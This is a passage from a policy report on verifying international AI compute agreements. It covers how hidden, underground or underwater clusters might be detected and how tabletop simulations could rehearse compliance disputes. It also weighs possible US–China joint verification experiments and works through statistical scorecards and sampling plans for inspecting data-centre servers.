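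**Dispersed clusters.** Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as violations require less computing, the search for hidden computing will fail before other parts of verification. They report that satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A host could stay under this size by dividing 100,000 chips among 20 sites. If trackers had an independent 30% chance of finding each site, they would almost certainly find at least one, but would find only six on average. One discovery might prove a violation, but most of the computing would remain hidden. If the sites shared a disguise, the trackers might miss all of them. The test could include several small clusters hidden in the same way to measure this risk.

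**Underground clusters.** An underground site still needs electricity and somewhere to release its heat. A trial with a cluster in an old mine would show whether teams can spot the vents and power lines, but not whether they can spot the digging, since the mine is already dug. Organizers could test that with older images of real tunnel projects. Scher and Thiergart note that geophysical methods for detecting underground construction are already in use, though public teams may not have access to the best of them.

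A factory that already uses a lot of power and cooling is a good place to hide an AI cluster. Scher and Thiergart doubt that analysts can use satellite images to tell AI data centers from other data centers, and think AI data centers may also be mistaken for other industrial buildings. If teams in a trial did well at finding disguised clusters from images alone, their results would weaken this objection. If they succeeded only with customs or sales records, an agreement would need to guarantee access to those records.

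*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers underwater clusters less likely than underground or disguised sites on land. A run using 100,000 H100s would need perhaps 150 to 200 megawatts, which undersea cables could supply, but large training runs need constant repairs. Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Once the cluster was running, satellites probably could not detect its heat except in shallow, calm water. Installation would be easier to notice, because perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables. Exercise organizers could cheaply test whether it would be noticed by asking teams to pick out unusual cable-laying voyages from ship-tracking records.

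The test would be easier than a search in a hostile country, because the large sites in the test would have gone through normal planning procedures and local people might discuss them online. A secretive state could suppress permits and news coverage, and it would have years to get better at hiding sites. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* argues that gigawatt-scale sites are hard to hide anyway, because they need thousands of construction workers and huge cooling systems. This argument is persuasive for the largest sites, but much less so for a cluster of 5,000 chips.

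### What intelligence agencies might add

Intelligence agencies can use everything the public can, along with better satellites, intercepted communications and informants. A good public score would therefore be more informative than a poor one, which would not prove that a state could hide a data center from the agencies.

It is unclear how closely the agencies watch computing in particular. IFP wants US agencies to develop ways of monitoring computing without the other side's cooperation and to improve their intelligence collection on foreign AI, which suggests IFP thinks they could do much better. ChinaTalk could only hope that Washington keeps a credible secret estimate of China's computing.

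Governments also find it hard to use secret intelligence without exposing its source, a worry that may have helped deter them from requesting challenge inspections for chemical weapons. With AI chips, they can be slow to act on it even at home. In November 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell demanded to know why the Commerce Department had not acted on a classified warning it received in May about Megaspeed, a company suspected of smuggling chips to China, according to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports*. Outsiders cannot judge whether the department was right to wait, because they cannot read the warning.

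A government can show a commercial satellite image to its allies, and to the country it accuses, without revealing secret sources. Outside analysts can also catch official mistakes, as seismologists did with U.S. estimates of Soviet nuclear tests. Intelligence agencies could take the sealed-list test too and keep their scores secret. If a government's analysts missed most sites below 10 megawatts, it would know not to sign an agreement that depended on finding them.

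## Tabletop simulations of compliance disputes

A tabletop simulation lets governments rehearse deciding whether to act on a suspicion raised by evidence such as a satellite image or a power meter reading. Scher and Thiergart exclude enforcement from their review, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) leaves to future work how an international agency should handle disputes over non-compliance.

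### Questions that equipment cannot answer

Negotiators have to settle who may demand an inspection and how often. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) reports that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Suppose that seismometers picked up 100 unexplained tremors a year, one of them a secret test, and that inspectors chose among them at random. Three inspections would give a 3% chance of reaching the test, and seven would give 7%. Real inspectors would choose the most suspicious tremors and do better. A tabletop exercise can show how players use such a quota, including whether they leave inspections unused because they are saving them for a more serious suspicion.

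A host that wants to keep inspectors out rarely has to refuse outright. It can ask for clarification, cite safety rules or offer access to a different room. These tactics exploit the wording of the agreement, so a red team attacking a network tap never encounters them.

Other governments also have to judge the accusation, often without seeing the accuser's intelligence. AI evidence makes this harder. Uppsala University (2026) contrasts sarin, which has no civilian use, with a cluster of chips that can train either medical models or cyberweapons. Chemical inspectors can test whether a substance is present, but AI inspectors may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. Two governments could accept the same sensor reading and still disagree about whether it justifies a public accusation.

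### The King's College London simulations

The student exercises that King's College London designed with Britain and Norway come closest to a rehearsed compliance dispute. They were more immersive than an ordinary tabletop exercise, but they were about an argument between hosts and inspectors. Norway had hosted eight by November 2016, according to Reistad (2016) in *Disarmament Verification*. Students attended lectures and then received a detailed briefing on the treaty's aims, the inspection procedures and the limits on access. Norway and the United Kingdom say this detail minimised confusion about the exercise itself.

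Brunts (2020), in *Brunts on Bowen and ElBahtimy and Hobbs and Moran*, reviews the book the King's researchers wrote about the project. In their scenario, inspectors visit an imaginary dismantlement plant where the chain of custody has broken. Nobody can observe the missing period afterward, so the two sides have to discuss what caused the break and negotiate whether to accept it. They would face much the same problem if a data center were missing a day of traffic records.

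The researchers found that trust played a "subtle but powerful role" in how players judged the gap. When the inspectors had no evidence to judge from, they relied on their view of the host. Norway and the United Kingdom want verification to produce high confidence however little the parties trust each other, and this finding suggests that will be hard to achieve whenever the record is incomplete.

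The evidence does not show how large the effect is. *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (Allen, Bowen and colleagues, 2016) describes tightly controlled simulations, but the data are qualitative and the themes it discusses come from six runs. It also says that adversarial players and deception need further study. An agreement between the United States and China would involve adversaries and probably have to guard against deception.

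Other arms control games have players write the rules before testing them. VeSPoTec's *Irreversibility and Compliance in Regional Nuclear Disarmament* describes a German exercise in which players representing fictional states with different stocks of nuclear material negotiated verification measures for each state. The organizers then confronted them with political tension, low trust and technical uncertainty. The players disagreed especially about how to make disarmament irreversible. This design is attractive for AI agreements because players who drafted a vague clause would soon have to apply it themselves.

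Tabletop simulations need more time than organizers tend to allow. In a student treaty negotiation that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes, verification was the hardest issue. A late compromise would have required several verification methods while leaving some choice about which ones, but the students did not reach consensus. Two and a half hours was too short to settle even provisions that nearly everyone supported.

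Computer games allow many more attempts. *Gameful Simulations for Exploring Nuclear Arms Control Treaty Verification* (McNeill, Borgo and colleagues, 2024) describes a turn-based game between a state and an inspectorate, which lets researchers test many scenarios quickly. The paper also reports that players need a good interface to manage all the information. Officials facing meter readings, job lists and traffic records from a data center would have the same difficulty.

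### Games about AI

Several AI exercises have simulated a crisis. The three described here did not center on a treaty inspection.

RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports on three sessions of a two-turn game. In the first turn, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, so the government lost the leverage it had in the first turn. Two of the six issues that dominated the discussions were when a wave of attacks becomes a national crisis rather than a routine problem, and how to deal with a developer the state had publicly backed, since acting against the company meant admitting a failure of governance. A host government accused of a violation could have the same reason to protect a company.

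Researchers at Georgia Tech piloted a half-day simulation in which faculty members played the roles of governments, companies and other organizations, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The participants responded to cyberattacks, a possible biological attack and rising international tension. The researchers wanted to assess how different actors might respond, but a single pilot can only suggest possible responses, not establish which are typical.

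HAIWIRE is an open-source game in which players respond to a randomly drawn AI incident and then to a series of random complications. A game takes a small group at least 20 minutes. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a version in which one AI player replaces the group and finishes in under a minute. In the example game, its answers covered the human and institutional sides of the incident as well as the technical one. Organizers could use such players to look for missing rules in a draft agreement before inviting officials, but a language model's choices would be poor evidence of how a minister would act.

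One of the many other AI games may have included an inspection dispute. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, already suggests holding tabletop games between rivals in track 2 talks, which are unofficial meetings of experts from competing countries. The proceedings say these games should help each side understand the other's intentions and bring up risks that nobody had considered.

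### An illustrative dispute

All the details of this dispute are invented. An agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires hosts to declare every large job. A declared site has 10,000 chips. For 20 days it has drawn more power than its declared jobs explain, and the excess would run about 1,000 chips. The meters could be wrong by 500 chips in either direction. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the possible violation looks like this:

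| Chips behind the excess | Operations after 20 days | When a training run would cross the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.5 × 10²³ | Day 58 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 × 10²³ | Day 29 |
| 1,500 | 1.04 × 10²⁴ | Day 20 |

The host may therefore have already broken the ban, be about to break it, or have only failed to declare a lawful job. Each team receives different information.

| Player | What it knows | What it does not know |
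|---|---|---|
| Site operator | The customer's name and the penalty for revealing it | What evidence the accuser holds |
| Host government | The operator's assurance that the job is lawful | Whether the operator is telling the truth |
| Inspecting state | The meter readings, and an informant's claim that the site is training a model | Who the customer is, and whether the informant is right |
| Third states | The meter readings, and whatever the two sides tell them | Everything the two sides withhold |

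A formal request for an inspection starts a 72-hour clock, after which a council of third states must give its finding. The main decisions are:

1. **Hour 0.** The inspecting state chooses between a private question and a formal request. A question lets an honest host explain without embarrassment, but it gives a cheat a warning before the clock starts. A request uses up one of the three inspections allowed each year.
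2. **Hour 12.** The operator pleads a confidential customer. The host government can override the contract, offer managed access or refuse.
3. **Hour 24.** The inspectors learn from the network tap that almost no data entered or left the hall during the 20 days. This fits a training run, but it also fits a scientific simulation that loaded its data beforehand. They must decide how much weight to give it.
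4. **Hour 36.** The host offers to let an independent examiner read the job's records, but wants ten days to obtain the customer's consent. The inspectors can agree, refuse, or agree only if the operator stops the job in the meantime.
5. **Hour 48.** The inspecting state decides whether to share the informant's claim with the third states, which might expose the informant.
6. **Hour 72.** The council finds compliance, a violation or an unresolved case. The two governments then decide whether to accept the finding.

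The offer at hour 36 is the most dangerous moment for the inspectors because a ten-day wait seems reasonable but, on the middle estimate, would let a secret training run cross the limit before the examiner saw anything. Pausing the job removes the advantage of delay, but it also punishes an innocent customer. The agreement should therefore state who can order a pause and who pays for it. If it doesn't, the players will discover the gap within the first half of the game.

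The tap reading tests whether players overreact to weak evidence. Suppose that the organizers tell the inspectors that 80% of training runs and 40% of lawful confidential jobs produce so little traffic. An inspector who had put the chance of training at 20% should raise it to

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 33%

If most players jump to 70%, they are treating an ambiguous reading as a confession.

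Organizers should decide in advance what actually happened, keep it from the inspectors and third states, and change it between runs. In one run the customer might be a drug company, in another a front for a forbidden project, and in a third the meter might be faulty.

Observers should sit with each team and record:

- the time of every request and reply, and who had to approve it
- each player's private estimate of the chance of a violation, before and after each new piece of evidence
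- the rule that players cite for each decision, and any decision for which they find no rule
- offers that a team considered but never made
- the reasons third states give for their votes, including reasons unrelated to the evidence

Recording members' private estimates as well as the team's final finding lets an observer see when a team accuses a host that most of its members believe, or clears one that they suspect.

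### Players without real stakes

Tabletop simulations are a poor guide to how often governments would cheat or refuse an inspection, because players face different incentives. A minister who wrongly accuses a host might lose the agreement, a risk that students in a simulation don't face. Players may also escalate because it makes a better game, or compromise because they want the session to go well. Brunts expects trust to matter far more when the two sides are adversaries and have something to gain from deception.

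Tabletop simulations can help show whether procedures work even when the players have little at stake, because the same rules would be missing in a real dispute. An American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011 supports this, although it was a live rehearsal of warhead dismantlement rather than a tabletop. According to a review by Los Alamos scientists, summarized in FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, the monitors did not expect to have to justify their checks on whether equipment was genuine. The hosts expected an equal part in those checks, since a mistake could lead monitors to conclude wrongly that they could not verify the dismantlement. The monitors found the hosts' questions controlling and rebuffed them, which made the hosts doubt the monitors' sincerity. The two countries were close allies with no treaty at stake, but they still quarreled over a point that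 a paragraph of agreed procedure could have settled.

But players find only the gaps their scenario leads them to, and some problems never come up in a tabletop exercise. Steinar Høibråten led the inspectors in NuDiVe, a hands-on exercise in verifying warhead dismantlement. NTI's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise* reports his view that the exercise's lessons could not be replicated behind a desk. Working with the technology revealed unforeseen difficulties, such as managing time. A tabletop player can inspect a hall of servers just by saying so, which takes no time, so the 72-hour limit in the illustrative dispute would mean little until a mock inspection had shown how long the work takes.

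Organizers can raise the stakes somewhat by inviting serving officials, who have reputations to protect, or by offering prizes, as IFP proposes for its contest on real clusters. They should also repeat the game with different people. Delegates at the 2011 London workshop on the UK–Norway Initiative warned that exercises might turn out differently with participants from other cultures and backgrounds. If teams from several countries all get stuck on the same clause, the negotiators should rewrite it.

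## Prospects for a joint US–China technical experiment

In a US–China experiment, two governments that distrust each other would try procedures that allies have rehearsed. By late November 2026 the two governments had begun talks on AI and agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Neither appears to have put a joint verification experiment on the agenda. The closest item was an exchange of practices for testing models before release.

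### What the governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The official dialogue on AI risks then lapsed until President Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart it. The first session took place in September during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

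At a summit in Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue and create the incident channel. Berkowitz, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. (The White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.) Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed the channel and a further round of talks in November. Trump told reporters that the United States would not slow down. He also saw little reason to share, because he believed his country led by at least a year. "I'm not looking to open it up", he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

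The most specific statement about technical cooperation came on November 10, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not commit to an exchange, and "best practices" could mean anything from a slide presentation to working test software.

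Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 for about an hour (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). According to the Chinese account relayed by Global Times (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The account does not mention slowing development.

Two further announcements followed on November 20, both from the American side:

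- Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement released after the talks includes this agreement.
- Trump said that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no content or timetable for them.

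Neither government appears to have published an account of the November round of the dialogue. The presidents planned to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. "Joint guardrails" might eventually include something that needs verification, but inspectors can't check them until the governments write them down.

### What experts want from the talks

IFP recommends that the dialogue cover which verification technologies the governments would use and whether each side would inspect the other or leave the work to a third party. The discussion would guide each country's domestic research, so even this recommendation does not call for a joint experiment. IFP also wants the two sides to develop matching guidelines for managing the risks of automated AI research. It notes that American and Chinese companies signed the same safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

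In the same report, IFP urges Washington to tighten its chip controls. It estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China and an eight-month lead in AI capabilities, and argues that a longer lead would give the United States more time and more leverage in negotiations. A Chinese negotiator could therefore reasonably suspect that verification would help keep China in second place.

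MacCarthy and Schonander propose something much more modest in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings Institution, 2026). Experts from the two countries would regularly exchange methods for finding and reducing a short list of risks, such as cyberattacks and help with building weapons. The two sides would not trade concessions. MacCarthy and Schonander think the dialogue might eventually include limits on AI, but only after the two sides have rebuilt some trust.

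The disagreement is mainly about whether preparing for verification would overload the talks. IFP regards the preparation as insurance that commits nobody to a slowdown, whereas MacCarthy and Schonander worry about treating the dialogue like an arms control negotiation. A small experiment could satisfy both if neither government had to limit anything to take part. MacCarthy and Schonander already want the sides to share testing protocols and red-teaming techniques, and trying those techniques together would go only a little further.

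A joint AI experiment would need technical specialists from both countries working alongside the diplomats. Specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories did this before the 1988 nuclear experiment. At the 2024 talks in Geneva, the United States sent technical experts, but China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted toward politics and trade. The need for specialists is a reason to worry about talks that began inside a trade negotiation.

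Several Chinese scholars favor narrow technical work. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarizes views from May 2026. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and suggests exchanges on safety evaluation and "joint or parallel scenario exercises". In a parallel exercise, each side could play through the same incident at home, and the two could then compare decisions. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports sharing evaluation and red-teaming methods, but says China would not accept being drawn into a framework that the United States had defined alone. By that standard, China should help design any verification device, not just approve an American one.

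Sun (2026) is more cautious in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*. He lists verification problems and a lack of trust among the obstacles to cooperation on nuclear weapons and AI, and would start with less sensitive subjects. None of these scholars speaks for the Chinese government.

Another proposal would give both sides practice at examining evidence together. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing body modeled partly on the two countries' talks about military encounters at sea. Through it, the two sides would agree on definitions, set procedures for notifying each other, and review incidents afterward. If a Chinese AI agent accidentally attacked an American company, for example, the review might require each side to explain its logs to the other. That would help prepare them for a dispute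 over a data center's records.

Trump may be the largest obstacle. He told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. A two-country experiment would not regulate anyone, so this objection does not strictly apply. But his reluctance to open American technology to China makes the choice of experiment important.

### Which joint work gives least away

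*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) considers four dangers of joint research with a rival: it might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm. The paper argues that verification and shared protocols are less challenging areas for cooperation than shared infrastructure and evaluations.

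Protocols probably leak the least information, because they are written procedures and standards that mostly record what both sides already know. The main danger is political, since a government may push for a standard that favors its own companies.

Verification is well suited to a joint experiment because it checks a claim that the host has already made. A method for confirming how much computing a training run used does not improve the next run. An evaluation, by contrast, tests what a model can do, and testing whether it could help build a biological weapon involves sensitive knowledge about such weapons. Sharing infrastructure is risky because a rival could use the chips to develop a harmful system as well as to study safety.

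Some verification methods, however, could expose sensitive information. Bucknall and colleagues warn that formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system meets a specification, could reveal properties of a model that its developers did not know about. Building a check into a chip may require detailed knowledge of the chip, and inspectors in a data center could learn about its security systems.

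For the chip problem, they suggest equipment that works without knowledge of the chip's design. They also cite the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over each other's territory using only certified sensors with an agreed resolution. A network tap that sends out only hashes follows the same principle.

Sabotage is harder to prevent. A country that helps design a verification device could build in a secret weakness and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues propose developing the equipment openly and paying large rewards to people who find flaws. This should work reasonably well for software, but publishing a design would not reveal a chip altered in the factory, which is the attack that worries Cankaya.

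The governments have therefore started with one of the harder subjects. If Bessent's exchange covers only general procedures, such as how many attempts a model gets at each task, it would resemble work on protocols. Sharing the test questions would be much riskier, at least for tests of dangerous capabilities. The published agenda omits verification, which the paper rates as less risky.

A country that leads in a technology can still benefit from sharing a safety device. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonations, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Early versions of the locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Equally simple verification equipment would be the easiest kind to share with China.

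### Three possible experiments

The three experiments below are hypothetical, and neither government has proposed them. The table lists them from least to most intrusive.

| Experiment | What each side exposes | Cost | What it could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both run the same test on an open-weight model | Its testing methods | Low: staff time and a little computing | Whether both governments get the same result |
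| Both attack the same verification device on old chips in a third country | Some of its attack techniques | Moderate: a few servers, spare devices and months of skilled work | Whether the device withstands the people most likely to attack it |
| Each hosts the other at a small declared cluster | Site layout, security routines and details of its chips | High: two prepared sites, escorts, interpreters and legal clearance | Whether inspectors can check a claim on a rival's premises |

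The two governments could run the same test on the same model. Each would download the model, and they would compare hashes to confirm that their files match. Kimi K3 would be a natural choice because UK AISI and CAISI have already tested it, and an American open-weight model could provide balance. The two sides would agree on the tasks and settings, then run the test on their own computers. Each would publish a hash of its scores before either revealed them, so neither could adjust its results to match the other's. Ordinary programming tasks would be safer than cyberattacks or biology questions.

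Even identical methods would produce slightly different scores. If each side attempts *N* tasks once, the standard error of the difference between their scores is at most

√(1 / (2*N*))

With 400 tasks, this is about 3.5 percentage points. A gap of more than about 7 points would therefore probably come from a difference in method, which each side could look for by repeating the test with the other's settings.

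This experiment tests measurement rather than verification, because neither side makes a claim that the other has reason to doubt. A small change would make it a test of verification. Each side could run the model on its own servers and answer questions sent by the other, but secretly switch to an altered model on some days. The other side would re-run a sample of the answers, as Amodo's pilot does, and say which days it thought the model had been altered. Checking those guesses against a sealed record of the switches would show how often it was right. The task would be much harder with a secret model, because the inspector could not re-run the answers on its own machines.

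In one possible experiment, red teams from both countries would attack identical copies of one device, such as a network tap, in a third country. Using old chips would reduce the risk that either side learns something valuable. A tap is a good choice because it works on cables and depends little on who made the chips.

A test rig with two eight-chip H100 servers would also be far below the November export rule's limit of about 758 H100s. Lawyers would still have to check other controls, including any on sharing technical information. The experiment could be politically awkward too, because Trump said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centers abroad, according to KJZZ.

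The attackers would be more realistic than those in Lucid's trial, because their governments might one day want to defeat the device. That also gives them a reason to hide what they find. Suppose each team has a 60% chance of finding a particular flaw, and a team that finds it reports it only half the time. The chance that at least one team finds the flaw is 84%, but the chance that anyone reports it is only 51%. That leaves a 33% chance that at least one government knows how to cheat while the device appears to have passed.

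Each country would have a reason to report any flaws it finds in the verification methods, because it would be an inspector as well as a host, and its rival may have found the same flaws and could use them to cheat. Organizers could also invite independent attackers, who would have no treaty obligations and so no reason to hide flaws so that they could cheat later.

In an exchange of visits, the United States and China would each declare a small cluster, perhaps 64 chips at a public research institute, and host a team from the other country for two weeks. A rule made up for the exercise would allow the clusters to run only inference. The hosts would follow sealed instructions, some of which would require them to break the rule, and the visitors would try to detect violations using network taps, power meters and recomputation.

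Only this experiment would test managed access between the two rivals, but it would also reveal the most information. Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while China develops its own, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's report. A Chinese host might therefore offer a cluster built with domestic chips. The visitors might first have to adapt their equipment to those chips, and would learn something about them.

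Security could cost more than the computers. IFP cites a RAND estimate of $37 million to $50 million for a small data center built to protect AI models from very capable spies. A research institute with no secret models would not need that much protection, but the figure suggests roughly what a host might have to spend before admitting foreign inspectors to a more sensitive site.

The second experiment would probably be the most useful relative to how much it exposes. The first would be easier to arrange because it fits within the exchange Bessent described. The visits could sensibly wait until the two sides had completed at least one of the other experiments, since a dispute over methods would be harder to settle while each side had staff inside the other's facilities.

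### How conditions differ from 1988

AI has no equivalent of the 1974 treaty and its 150-kiloton limit. The closest is the understanding on military decisions, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. That understanding would also be a poor subject for a first experiment, because a person's approval of an attack might be one keystroke in a secret command system, which an outsider would have no way to measure.

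A joint experiment does not require a treaty. The United States ran its 1967 dismantlement test without one, and Britain and Norway did the same with their exercises. But equipment designed before a treaty exists may not suit the one eventually signed, so the experimenters should choose a tool that many agreements would need, such as a network tap.

Scientists could also start before their governments do, as the private American group did with its seismic stations in 1986. Bucknall and colleagues report that Chinese researchers have been Americans' most frequent foreign co-authors on AI safety papers since 2017. Unofficial talks between Western and Chinese academics have identified verification research as a possible area of cooperation. Researchers would still have to comply with export controls, and only governments could provide access to sensitive sites.

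Another difference is that the two governments controlled the test grounds and the bombs in 1988, whereas private companies own most of the leading American AI models and the data centers that run them, and can refuse to take part. Anthropic's chief executive turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access to Claude Mythos, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, who want access to American models kept off the agenda entirely. An experiment can avoid the problem at first by using public clusters and open-weight models. The chemical weapons negotiators eventually moved on to commercial plants, and AI inspectors would likewise have to move on to commercial data centers, because the most important computers are privately owned.

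Chip controls could stop a joint experiment before it begins. During the Cold War, export restrictions blocked a planned American seismic station in Obninsk. The November rule on remote access to chips came three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Global Times reports that two Chinese ministries objected. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that safety talks and export controls can proceed separately. They cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants stricter controls but thinks they would not rule out cooperation on safety.

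This separation would suit the United States better than China. He Weiwen, a Chinese trade expert quoted by Global Times, says Washington needs to address the harm its measures have done to relations. Beijing could accept an experiment on old chips without dropping its complaint, or it might withhold cooperation to pressure Washington. Both presidents still met in Shenzhen, which suggests that a new chip rule need not end the talks.

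The hardest difference to overcome is the speed at which AI changes. The rock at Semipalatinsk stayed the same, so a single measured explosion helped scientists interpret tests from many years earlier. AI developers, however, keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. IFP says that training efficiency may be improving by a factor of at least ten each year. At a factor of ten, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need only 500 in about 16 months. The power readings in the illustrative data center inspection had an error equivalent to 500 chips, so inspectors who could easily detect the run today might miss an equally capable one by early 2028.

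The first explosion in the 1988 experiment came eight months after a summit agreement. On the same schedule, an AI experiment agreed in Miami in December 2026 would begin in August 2027, by which time training efficiency would have improved almost fivefold. Taps, seals and rules for visitors should go out of date more slowly than limits on computing. An open-weight model and a set of old chips would not change during the preparations, but results from them would be weaker evidence about the newest systems.

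## What an AI verification trial should measure

Organizers of an AI trial need to decide beforehand what to count and how good the result has to be. Otherwise, American and Chinese teams could attack the same network tap, agree on everything that happened, and still disagree about whether the tap had passed. In 1988 CORRTEX worked about as well as promised, but one of its readings was above the treaty limit, and a Soviet headline called that a violation.

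Nobody appears to have published a general scorecard for AI verification trials. The one below is a synthesis of the nuclear, chemical and AI cases.

| Measure | What to record | How a good score can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | Share of planted violations that inspectors fail to report, by type and size | The attackers were weak or kept repeating one trick |
| False alarms | Accusations against hosts that complied, per inspection | Inspectors who never accuse anyone have none |
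| Secrets exposed | Items on a sealed list that a separate team can work out | The list left out something important |
| Time to detection | Time from the start of a violation to a finding | The clock started at the first alert |
| Cost and slowdown for the host | Equipment, staff time and lost computing | The servers had little work to do during the trial |
| Inspector effort | Working hours per site, including analysis | The people who designed the equipment ran it |
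| Repeatability | How often a second team reaches the same finding | Both teams made the same mistaken assumption |
| Recovery | Time to restore monitoring after a failure, and computing left unaccounted for | The staff knew the failure was coming |

A trial has to report these measures together because improving one often worsens another. In FT-34, for example, X-rays helped inspectors catch more fakes but also exposed many more secrets.

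### How large a violation has to be

A miss rate means little unless the trial defines how large a violation inspectors have to catch. For nuclear inspections, the IAEA sets a "significant quantity" for each material, roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into finished bomb parts. Plutonium metal would take 7 to 10 days, while low-enriched uranium would take 3 to 12 months, so inspectors can check the uranium less often. A performance target combines this conversion time with the significant quantity. It might, for example, require a certain probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period.

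AI has no agreed equivalent. Cankaya lists as an open question what scale of cheating would matter. Baker and colleagues limit their study to uses of thousands of chips for several months, but they do not propose this as a threshold.

Negotiators could derive a threshold from the limit in their agreement. Suppose the agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Twenty servers, each with eight H100 chips performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would take about six months to reach that limit. Fifty servers would take about 72 days. A reasonable target might then be a 95% chance of detecting 20 servers used to cheat within six months.

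### Choosing which servers to inspect

Suppose a site has *N* servers, *m* of which are secretly training a model, and inspectors choose *n* servers at random. C(*N*, *n*) is the number of different groups of *n* servers they could draw. Of those groups, C(*N* − *m*, *n*) contain no violating server. All groups are equally likely, so the chance of catching at least one violating server is

1 − C(*N* − *m*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*) ≈ 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*m*

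The approximation treats each violating server independently. Each has a 1 − *n*/*N* chance of being missed by the sample, and the inspectors fail only if all *m* are missed.

If 20 of 1,000 servers are in violation and inspectors check 140, the chance of finding at least one violating server is 95.3% by the exact formula and 95.1% by the approximation. The IAEA also plans its inspections with an approximation. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* reports that the agency's sample sizes were never more than three items larger than the exact method required.

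So far the inspectors recognize every violation they look at. *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality* describes how nuclear inspectors learn to separate the probability of selecting a bad item from the probability of identifying it. If inspectors recognize a violating server only half the time, the chance of catching at least one falls to

1 − (1 − 0.5 × 140/1,000)²⁰ ≈ 77%

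The table shows how both cases depend on the number of violating servers, with 140 of 1,000 inspected.

| Violating servers | Inspectors always recognize them | Inspectors recognize them half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 7% |
| 5 | 53% | 30% |
| 10 | 78% | 52% |
| 20 | 95% | 77% |
| 50 | over 99% | 97% |

To get back to a 95% chance of catching a host with 20 violating servers, the inspectors would have to examine about 278 servers. Even this assumes that the disguise works or fails independently on each server. If all 20 use the same disguise, with a 50% chance that it works on all of them and a 50% chance that it works on none, inspecting 140 servers gives only about a 48% chance of catching the host.

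The threshold for what counts as a violation affects how many servers inspectors must examine even more than the disguise does. If the threshold were 1,000 chips, or 125 servers, inspectors who always recognized a violation could examine about 24 servers and have a 95% chance of finding one. If it were two servers, they would need to examine about 780. At the pace of efficiency gains that IFP describes, two servers could match 20 of today's within about a year. A threshold for AI therefore needs a date for its next revision, unlike the 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium.

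These calculations cover only the servers on the host's list and hold only if the inspectors choose at random. Organizers can work out the selection probability without running a trial, but they need one to measure the recognition probability, which depends on how well the equipment and the people perform against someone who is trying to fool them.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a red team tries 30 attacks and the inspectors catch them all. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The highest miss rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

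*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

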